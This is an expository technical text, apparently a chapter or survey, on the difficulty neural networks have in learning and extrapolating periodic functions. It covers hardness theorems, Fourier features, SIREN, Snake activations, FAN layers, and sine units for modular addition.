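A periodic function of many variables can be hard to learn for a reason that applies to any network. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, considered targets of the form ψ(w*·x), where ψ is periodic and x has d coordinates. The unknown vector w* gives the direction in which the wave runs, and its length gives the frequency.

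Suppose the target is cos(2πw*·x), the inputs follow a standard bell curve, and the learner already has the right form, cos(2πw·x), so that only w is missing. If both vectors are longer than about 1, the mean squared error is very nearly

1 − exp(−2π²|w − w*|²) − exp(−2π²|w + w*|²).

When w is a distance of 1 from w* and far from −w*, the error differs from 1 by about three billionths. The error surface is almost perfectly flat except for narrow minima at w* and −w*. Gradient descent has no other local minima to get stuck in, but the slope gives almost no indication of where these two are.

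With a single input, a grid search easily gets around this flatness. If w* lies between 0 and 10, trying every multiple of 0.2 takes 51 guesses, and one of them lands inside the pit. With ten inputs, a similar grid has more than 10¹⁷ points.

Shamir's theorem extends the argument to any model trained on such a target, including deep networks and networks with periodic units. At any setting of the weights, the gradient is almost the same for nearly every direction of w*. For normally distributed inputs, the variation in the gradient shrinks exponentially with the smaller of d and the squared length of w*. Rounding errors or sampling noise soon exceed this variation. Unless the number of steps is exponentially large, training returns the same function whatever the target was.

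The theorem needs many inputs and a direction chosen at random, so it doesn't apply to sin(x). It also doesn't apply when part of the target varies slowly. Unlike a fast cosine, the target in the earlier experiment with 300 inputs had such a part, the term 3t, where t was the position along the hidden direction. A gradient can pick up this term directly.

The theorem covers only gradient-based methods. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, found that whether any algorithm can do better depends on noise. Suppose the frequency is at least 2√d and each target value has a small error, no smaller than some fixed power of 1/d. Any algorithm that learned such a cosine in polynomial time, even slightly better than a constant guess, would also yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.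 The data do contain enough information to identify the cosine, because an exponentially slow search can find it from a modest number of samples.

When there is almost no noise, a fast method can recover w* from only d + 1 samples. Taking the inverse cosine of a target value gives the position along the wave, except for a sign and an unknown whole number of periods. Any d + 1 inputs with d coordinates satisfy a linear relation, which relates those whole numbers to one another. An algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices recovers them, and solving ordinary linear equations then gives w*. The method tolerates errors no larger than roughly exp(−d³). Without noise, the obstacle is therefore gradient-based training, while with noise it appears to be the problem itself.

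*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result to targets that are small ReLU networks. It constructs a network with one hidden layer whose output repeats with period 1 between −R and R and is zero to the left of that range. The number of units is proportional to R. If R is large enough, normally distributed inputs almost never fall outside the range, so the samples look the same as those from a periodic function. A ReLU network of modest size can then represent the target exactly, but under the same cryptographic assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it from noisy samples.

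## Networks with periodic inputs or activations

A single sine unit can represent sin(x) exactly over the whole number line, and a network that receives sin(x) as an input needs only one weight to do so. A sine is therefore easy to represent once the network has a periodic input or activation of the right frequency. The methods below differ mainly in how the network gets that frequency, which affects how fast it learns and how well it extrapolates.

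### Fourier features

Fourier features change only the network's input. Instead of x, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the network receives cos(2πbx) and sin(2πbx) for a list of frequencies b. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, worked out how this changes training.

The kernel of a network depends on how similar its inputs are. Multiplying the features of two points x and x′ entry by entry and adding up the products gives

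cos(2πb₁(x − x′)) + … + cos(2πb_m(x − x′)).

This similarity depends only on the distance between the points, so the kernel does too. If the frequencies are whole numbers and the training points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the kernel's eigenvectors are sines, and the list of frequencies controls their eigenvalues.

With b = 1 alone, the features place x on a circle, and the eigenvalues of a ReLU network fall as 1/k², as before. Adding higher frequencies to the list makes the similarity between inputs drop faster with distance. For example, in a sine with 17 waves, a crest and the next trough are 1/34 apart. With b = 1 alone, their similarity is 0.98 of the maximum, so the corrections at the crest and the trough nearly cancel. With all frequencies from 1 to 16 in equal amounts, their similarity is exactly 0, so training can raise the crest and lower the trough at the same time.

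Making the kernel depend only on the distance between inputs also helps by itself. Tancik and colleagues found that a plain ReLU network learned a single bump centred at zero but struggled to learn the same bump moved sideways. Adding the b = 1 features removed the difference.

### Choosing the frequencies

Strengthening the high-frequency inputs does not always improve a network's predictions. In another experiment, Tancik and colleagues trained networks with four layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 32 samples of a random curve in which higher-frequency waves were smaller. The inputs contained the frequencies j = 1 to 16 with strength 1/jᵖ, so a smaller p meant stronger high frequencies. The training error fell steadily as p decreased, but the error at points between the samples was lowest at p = 1. When p was larger, the network practically never learned the fast parts of the curve, and when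 p was smaller, it fitted the samples but added fast wiggles between them.

Random frequencies gave the same trade-off. Sixteen randomly drawn frequencies could match the full set, and the spread of their distribution mattered far more than its shape. The best spread depended on the target. When networks learned to reproduce images from pixel positions, a spread of 10 worked best for photographs and 14 for pictures of text. The researchers found these values by testing several on other images.

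On photographs, adding the features raised the signal-to-noise ratio at pixels left out of training from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels, reducing the squared error to about a quarter of its value without them. On text, the ratio rose from 18.4 to 30.5 decibels.

Tancik and colleagues also let the optimiser adjust the frequencies during training, but the frequencies barely moved from their starting values and the results did not improve. In *A Novel Fourier Feature Network for Solving Partial Differential Equations*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) used a single layer of fixed random sines and cosines and calculated the output weights directly by least squares. They still had to try scaling factors one by one and keep the one with the smallest error, so slow gradient descent on the output weights is not the reason a good starting scale matters.

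### Continuing the wave with Fourier features

When all the feature frequencies are whole numbers, the features have the same values at x and x + 1, so the network's output repeats with period 1 whatever its weights. This lets the network extrapolate, but with a period that the designer chose. The extrapolation is correct only if the target also repeats with period 1, which requires a whole number of waves between 0 and 1.

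Powell and colleagues trained their networks on x up to 0.7 and tested extrapolation from there to 1, still within that period. The Fourier features had the frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling 15 times. A third set of networks received x as 16 binary digits. The table shows the median errors over five random starts for x between 0.7 and 1, where a flat line scores 1.

| Waves between 0 and 1 | Plain number | Fourier features | Binary digits |
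|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 22.6 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.018 |
| 17 | 0.990 | 0.353 | 0.293 |

The networks with Fourier features fitted the training range almost perfectly in all three cases, but at 22.6 waves they predicted no better than a flat line outside that range.

They succeed at 24 waves because shifting x by one half changes only the features of frequency 1. A network that ignores those features gives the same output at x as at x − ½, so between 0.7 and 1 it repeats what it learned between 0.2 and 0.5. When the full range holds 24 waves, a shift of one half is 12 complete waves, so the copy is exact. If the total is ε more than an even number, the copy is ε/2 of a wave out of step, and its error score is 2·sin(πε/2).

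Powell and colleagues tested this formula by moving the number of waves gradually away from 8, 16 and 32, and the Fourier networks' errors stayed within about 20 per cent of it. The networks had copied a stretch of training data, and the copy was right only when the number of waves suited the chosen frequencies. At 22.6 waves, a pure copy would score 1.66 but the network scored 0.97, so it was doing something else there, although the result was still not useful.

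### Binary digits

The binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1 stand for ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so 0.8125 is 1101 followed by zeros. As functions of x, the digits are square waves with frequencies 1, 2, 4 and so on. If a network receives these digits as inputs and is trained only on x below 0.7, each of the first two digits takes both values in training, but only in the combinations 00, 01 and 10. Every x from 0.75 up starts with 11, a combination absent from the training data.

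One rule would work for any number of waves c. The phase of the wave at x is 2πcx, so a 1 in the first binary digit of x adds πc to the phase, a 1 in the second adds πc/2, and a 1 in each later digit adds half as much as in the one before. A network that had learned to add these amounts would be accurate all the way to x = 1. Powell and colleagues do not propose a mechanism, but their results suggest that the networks do not learn this rule reliably. In a sweep from 4 to 32 waves, the errors of the binary networks reached 0.9 to 1.1 in narrow bands near 5.3, 9.2, 14.8, 17.2 and 30.7 waves, although the rule would work as well there as anywhere else.

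However, the binary networks were not copying. At 22.6 waves, their output between 0.7 and 1 differed from their output half a unit earlier by about as much as the true wave differs from itself over the same shift.

The method needs training data that extend beyond ½, because otherwise the first digit is always 0. It also needs many samples. With 500 samples on the whole range, about 350 of them for training, the network did not fit even the training data at 22.6 waves. With 1,000 samples the extrapolation error was 0.62, and with 10,000 it was 0.018. The digits only cover inputs up to 1, so a forecaster with ten years of data who wants to predict two more has to divide the time by twelve years before training.

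### Why gradient descent misses the frequency

The other approach is to use sine as the activation function, so that training can find the frequency. Ziyin and colleagues argue that sine units are hard to train because sine rises and falls. Shifting a unit's summed input by 2π gives the same output, so there are infinitely many local minima. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings, so it gives no information about this repetition.

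A single unit sin(wx) shows the difficulty. Suppose the target makes many waves over the training range, and the unit makes d waves more or fewer. If the training points are evenly spread, the mean squared error is about

1 − sin(πd)/(πd).

| Waves too many or too few (d) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.43 | 1.22 (a peak) |
| 2.46 | 0.87 (a local minimum) |
| 3.47 | 1.09 (a peak) |
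| 4.48 | 0.93 (a local minimum) |

Gradient descent reaches the right frequency only if it starts within about 1.43 waves of it. From further away, it settles in one of the shallow minima. If the height of the unit's wave also adapts, the pit around the right answer is narrower still, one wave on each side. (Shamir's calculation in the previous section found no extra minima because its inputs followed a bell curve, which has no sharp ends.)

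Training on a longer range of the same wave makes the correct frequency harder to find, although it also determines that frequency more precisely. Doubling the range doubles the number of waves in it, so a given error in w puts the unit out of step by twice as many waves by the end, and the dip in the loss around the correct frequency becomes half as wide.

A layer with many sine units has an easier way to reduce the error, which is to mix waves of the wrong frequencies. Suppose the target makes 10.5 waves between −½ and ½, and two units make 10 and 11 waves. Their average is

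½·[sin(20πx) + sin(22πx)] = sin(21πx)·cos(πx).

Near the middle of the range, this mixture almost exactly matches the target. It fades to zero towards the ends and returns inverted outside the range. Adding units with 9 and 12 waves, and further ones, can improve the fit inside the range. But every such mixture repeats after a distance of 1, while the target changes sign over that distance, so the forecast for the next stretch stays inverted however good the fit.

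### SIREN

Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, made deep sine networks trainable by choosing the starting weights carefully. Their network, SIREN, uses a sine as the activation function in every hidden layer. It stores a signal, such as an image, in its weights. For an image, it takes a position as input and outputs a colour. Without carefully chosen starting weights, the network learned slowly and was inaccurate.

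When the weighted sum entering a sine unit ranges over more than half a period, the unit's output has a variance of about ½. If a layer takes n such outputs as inputs and draws its weights uniformly from −√(6/n) to √(6/n), each weight has variance 2/n, and the weighted sum entering the next sine has variance n·(2/n)·½ = 1. The weighted sums therefore have the same variance in every layer, and adding layers does not change the output's distribution.

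A spread of 1 also keeps the frequencies in a SIREN from growing quickly from layer to layer. Passing a wave through a second sine creates new frequencies. For a wave of height 1, sin(sin(x)) is 0.88·sin(x) plus 0.04·sin(3x) and smaller terms. For a wave of height π, the sin(3x) term, at 0.67, is larger than the sin(x) term, at 0.57.

The high frequencies have to come from the first layer, where Sitzmann and colleagues multiply each unit's total input by 30. For an input from −1 to 1 and a weight of 1, a sine unit then completes about 9.5 cycles, compared with a third of a cycle without the factor. The units therefore start out spread over a range of frequencies, and most targets have some units close to their frequency. Robin and colleagues point out that 30 suits particular applications and network sizes, so this is another frequency scale that has to be chosen.

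SIREN learns fine detail quickly. Sitzmann and colleagues used it to fit a single image in a few hundred steps. On a short video, SIREN reached a signal-to-noise ratio of nearly 30 decibels, about 5 decibels higher than a ReLU network. Both tasks involve signals inside the training range, so the results are evidence about learning speed, not extrapolation.

A network may not need periodic units just to learn fast waves as quickly as slow ones. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a review of such networks, asks whether periodicity is essential or only one way to produce a suitable hidden representation. The hat network in the previous section supports the second possibility, since it learned fast and slow waves at similar speeds even though hat units are not periodic.

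### Snake and its theorem

To get a repeating unit that is easier to train, Ziyin and colleagues proposed the Snake activation function,

Snake(z) = z + sin²(az)/a,

where the constant a sets the frequency of the ripple. Its slope is 1 + sin(2az), which is never negative, so the function never falls. In image classification, networks with Snake units were about as accurate as ReLU networks, while plain sine units performed more like tanh.

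Their "universal extrapolation theorem" concerns a smooth enough periodic function f and one hidden layer of Snake units. As the number of units grows, suitable weights bring the output as close to f as desired, over the whole number line at once if f is continuous. Two units with opposite input weights show why. For a = 1,

Snake(z) + Snake(−z) = 2·sin²(z) = 1 − cos(2z).

The linear parts cancel, leaving a pure cosine. Such pairs, with frequencies that match the period of f, add up to its Fourier series. Ziyin and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for ordinary sine and cosine units.

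In one experiment, a Snake network with a = 10, trained on sin(x), continued the wave beyond the training data with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height.

Belcak and Wattenhofer used the same set-up on a range of signals and found that Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate, whether a was fixed or trainable. The networks often raised their frequencies instead of finding the right one. The ripple in Snake has height 1/a, so at a high frequency the unit is close to a straight line, and the network can use such units to interpolate between the training points, much as a lookup table would. In another test, a network with a single Snake unit had to learn a Snake function with a = 1, with its own a starting between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs settled at a wrong value close to where they had started, and only a small minority found 1.

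These failures do not contradict the theorem, which states only that good weights exist. Those weights depend on the period, which is not known in advance. Training does not reliably find them, because the minimum in the training error around the right frequency is narrow and many other settings fit the training range as well. The universal approximation theorem also guarantees that good weights exist but not that training will find them. Finding them is harder here because they have to be right far from the data.

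Small errors also matter more outside the training range. Snake(x/2) + Snake(−x/2) equals 1 − cos(x). If training makes the second output weight 0.99 instead of 1, the linear terms no longer cancel, and a slope of 0.005 remains. The resulting error is too small to see over one wave, but after 100 waves it is about 3, while the wave itself is only 2 high from trough to crest.

The two sets of experiments differ on how often training succeeds. Ziyin and colleagues show a successful fit to one sine, while Belcak and Wattenhofer ran dozens of networks on several kinds of signal, so their result is the better guide to typical behaviour.

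### A sine network that extrapolates

Robin and colleagues showed that a network can learn the frequency of a periodic function by gradient descent, given suitable starting weights and a suitable error measure. Their network is a sum of terms aᵢ·sin(ωᵢx) + bᵢ·cos(ωᵢx), in which the frequencies ωᵢ and the amplitudes aᵢ and bᵢ are all trainable.

When its starting values were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the network fitted the training range but not the continuation. Few units started at high frequencies, and those frequencies were hard to reach in training. Many units also kept small amplitudes at unrelated frequencies, so their sum looked periodic over the training range but not beyond it, as in the example with 10 and 11 waves.

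One part of the remedy is to space the starting frequencies evenly, at π/R, 2π/R, 3π/R, ..., for a training range of length R. Neighbouring units then differ by half a cycle over the range, so any target frequency up to the highest starting frequency is within a quarter of a cycle of some unit, well inside the pit in the loss around the target.

The second part is a penalty that discourages sharing a wave among several units. For each unit, it adds −exp(−r) to the error, where r is the height of the unit's wave. Two units with the same frequency can produce a wave of height 2 with heights 1 and 1, which adds −0.74, or with heights 2 and 0, which adds −1.14. The second total is lower, so training concentrates the wave in one unit. A penalty on the sum of the heights would treat both options alike. The weight of the penalty fades during training, so that by the end the network is trained only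 to fit the data.

On the cosine that a ReLU network could not continue, this network's error beyond 100 periods was several orders of magnitude lower than that of the other networks tested, including ReLU, tanh and Snake networks. Its starting frequency nearest to the target was off by only 0.18 of a wave.

A target made of 25 related waves was harder. The learned frequencies were not exact multiples of the lowest one, and the error grew with distance. A frequency that is wrong by 0.1 per cent puts a wave a tenth of a period out of step after 100 periods, causing errors of up to 0.62 for a wave of amplitude 1.

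Robin and colleagues present the method as a demonstration for theorists rather than a practical tool. Their network took about 13 minutes to estimate a frequency from 100 samples. The standard method, which picks the highest peak in the data's frequency spectrum, took less than a second.

That method searches over frequencies instead of following a gradient, and search also worked best in the benchmark by Belcak and Wattenhofer. They trained populations of small ReLU networks, each with a candidate period p. Each network received the remainder of x after division by p, along with a separate part for any linear trend. The search started with candidates spread over a range, trained a network for each, and formed new candidates from those with the lowest error on held-out training points. These populations did better than the recurrent networks, which did better than the networks with periodic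 activations.

Dividing the input by the guessed period p and keeping the remainder turns extrapolation into interpolation. The remainder lies between 0 and p, so if the guess is right, the ReLU network never receives an input outside its training range. A standard network can therefore continue a periodic function indefinitely once something else supplies the period.

### Sines in general-purpose networks

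*FAN* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Fourier Analysis Networks, which build sines and cosines into general-purpose layers. In each hidden layer, a quarter of the outputs are cosines of weighted sums of the inputs, a quarter are sines of the same sums, and the rest are ordinary units. Because the sines and cosines share weights, the layer has about a quarter fewer weights than a standard one. The layer can also learn functions that do not repeat, because training can set the weights of the periodic part to zero, so that only the ordinary part depends on the input.

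In the plots by Dong and colleagues, FAN followed sin(x) and more complicated periodic functions both inside and outside the training range, where ordinary networks, Transformers and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks failed. They also put FAN layers into a Transformer that forecast weather, traffic, exchange rates and electricity data. Its average mean squared error fell by 15.6 per cent, from 0.994 to 0.839.

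FAN's forecasts are useful in practice, but they are weaker evidence of extrapolation because the forecaster receives the last 96 values and can continue a cycle from them without knowing the time. FAN also learns its frequencies during training, so its design doesn't remove the narrow minimum in the loss around the correct frequency. The plotted successes don't show how often training finds that minimum.

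Later evidence is less favourable. Liu and colleagues tested FANformer, a Transformer version of the idea, alongside other models on combined repeating digit sequences. The table gives the percentage of digits each model got right.

| Task | Model | Combinations seen in training | Held-out combinations | Periods outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the sequences | Transformer | 94.7 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
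| Adding the sequences | FANformer | 89.5 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
| Circular convolution | Transformer | 80.6 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Circular convolution | FANformer | 47.4 | 34.6 | 24.9 |

FANformer did better on held-out combinations, but on new periods in the addition task it was slightly worse than the plain Transformer. Its advantage in the convolution task came with a much poorer fit to the training data. Three of the researchers also worked on the original FAN paper, so they had little reason to make FAN look bad. The test does not contradict the original plots, because its periods are lengths of token sequences, while the plots show a wave over a single numerical input. But it shows that sine units are not enough for a network to handle new periods in general.

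### Adding numbers around a circle

Modular addition means adding whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. For p = 10, the answer is the last digit of the sum. The answer repeats every time the sum grows by p, so the task is periodic, and sine units suit it unusually well.

In Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, the network receives m numbers between 0 and p − 1 in the form of counts, one for each value. Two hidden sine units are enough, whatever m is. The weight for the value r is 2πr/p in both units, so the total in each is 2πS/p, where S is the sum. One unit outputs sin(2πS/p). The other has a bias of π/2 and outputs cos(2πS/p). The network then gives each possible answer q the score

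sin(2πq/p)·sin(2πS/p) + cos(2πq/p)·cos(2πS/p) = cos(2π(S − q)/p),

and picks the highest. For 7 + 8 + 9 with p = 10, each step of 1 turns the angle by 36 degrees. The sum 24 gives 864 degrees, which is two full turns and 144 degrees, the angle of 4. The answer 4 scores 1, while 3 and 5 score 0.81.

ReLU units have no such shortcut. Huang and Li prove that a hidden layer of ReLU units that is always right needs at least

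(m − p)/(p + 2)

units. For p = 10 and m = 1,000, this is 82.5, so the layer needs at least 83.

The proof works by counting kinks and crossings, as for the sine wave. Start with 1,000 zeros and change them to ones, one at a time. The right answer cycles through the digits 0 to 9, changing at every step. Each of the d hidden units adds at most one kink, and a kink can affect at most two steps, so all ten scores are straight lines on at least 1,000 − 2d steps. During each of these steps, the score of the old answer has to drop below the score of the next one, so the difference between them crosses zero. There are ten such differences, one for each pair of neighbouring answers, and each has at most d + 1 straight pieces with at most one crossing per piece. Therefore 1,000 − 2d is at most 10(d + 1), which gives the bound.

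Huang and Li also prove that a ReLU layer without biases cannot handle two different lengths m unless both leave the same remainder when divided by p. Without biases, multiplying all the counts by a positive number multiplies all the scores by the same number, so the network gives the same answer for three ones as for four ones. Biases remove this obstacle but not the bound from the kinks. A unit with a bias still has at most one kink along the path, so any fixed ReLU layer fails once m is large enough.

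In experiments with p = 53 and p = 97, networks with 1,024 hidden units were trained on sums of 2 to 19 numbers. With enough training examples, the sine networks were almost perfect on sums of up to 811 numbers. The ReLU networks did poorly even at the lengths used in training and fell to chance accuracy on long sums. The networks in the main comparison had no bias terms, which hurts ReLU more than sine. The plots for that comparison also use whichever weight penalty strength gave the best test accuracy, so they somewhat overstate how well both kinds of network perform.

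The whole-number inputs help explain why sine units work here but not on a plain number. For a whole-number count n, sin((w + 2π)n) equals sin(wn), so adding 2π to a weight changes nothing, and no weight is more than π from an equivalent of its ideal value. When the input can be any real number, that distance has no such limit. Sine networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent still improved much more slowly on new examples than those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and never became as accurate.

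### Sine codes for number tokens

Standard networks can also learn sines when their inputs are tokens. Huang and Li cite 2023 studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues that analysed networks trained on modular addition. The networks represented each number as an angle and added numbers by rotation. Such networks often memorise the training examples first and become accurate on new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking.

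A network that reads tokens can store a periodic function as a table of values because its vocabulary is finite. For each token, it looks up a list of learned numbers called an embedding. With ten tokens for the digits 0 to 9, an embedding entry equal to cos(2πn/10) consists of ten stored values: 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and so on. These values cover every possible input, so the network does not have to approximate a curve with a limited number of kinks or extrapolate past the last token.

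Spectral bias does not slow the network down either, because tokens have no built-in order. As plain numbers, 3 and 4 are close together and 3 and 9 are not. As separate tokens, all pairs are equally different at the start. The kernel then has one value α between a token and itself and another value β between any two different tokens. For an error pattern e that adds up to zero over the vocabulary, the correction at token i is proportional to

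α·eᵢ + β·(the sum of the other errors) = (α − β)·eᵢ.

Any non-constant cosine that completes a whole number of cycles over the vocabulary sums to zero, so its eigenvalue is α − β whatever its frequency. A very wide network therefore learns high-frequency and low-frequency cosines over the tokens at the same speed.

Sines are more useful than an arbitrary table because they allow the network to combine tokens it has not met together. If the embeddings hold the sine and cosine of each number's angle, then

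cos(2π(a + b)/p) = cos(2πa/p)·cos(2πb/p) − sin(2πa/p)·sin(2πb/p),

and the same formula works for every pair a and b. All four values lie between −1 and 1, so a ReLU network only has to approximate multiplication on a bounded range, which it can do well.

A large language model also stores a learned vector for each number token, so it can use the same codes for numbers that are single tokens. For longer numbers, it has to combine several tokens, and how hard this is depends on the period. In decimal notation, a wave over the whole numbers with period 10 depends only on the last digit. With period 7, every digit affects the phase, and the model has to add up the digits' contributions.

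The sine experiment by Liu and colleagues was harder because the period of sin(x) does not line up with decimal digits. Their training inputs also ended at 3π, about 9.4, so the models never saw the extra digit before the decimal point that any x of 10 or more needs. In their tests on combined sequences, they used fixed embeddings from an existing language model, so the models could not learn to encode sine in the embeddings, the most direct place to do so. Those results may therefore understate what a Transformer with trainable embeddings would learn.
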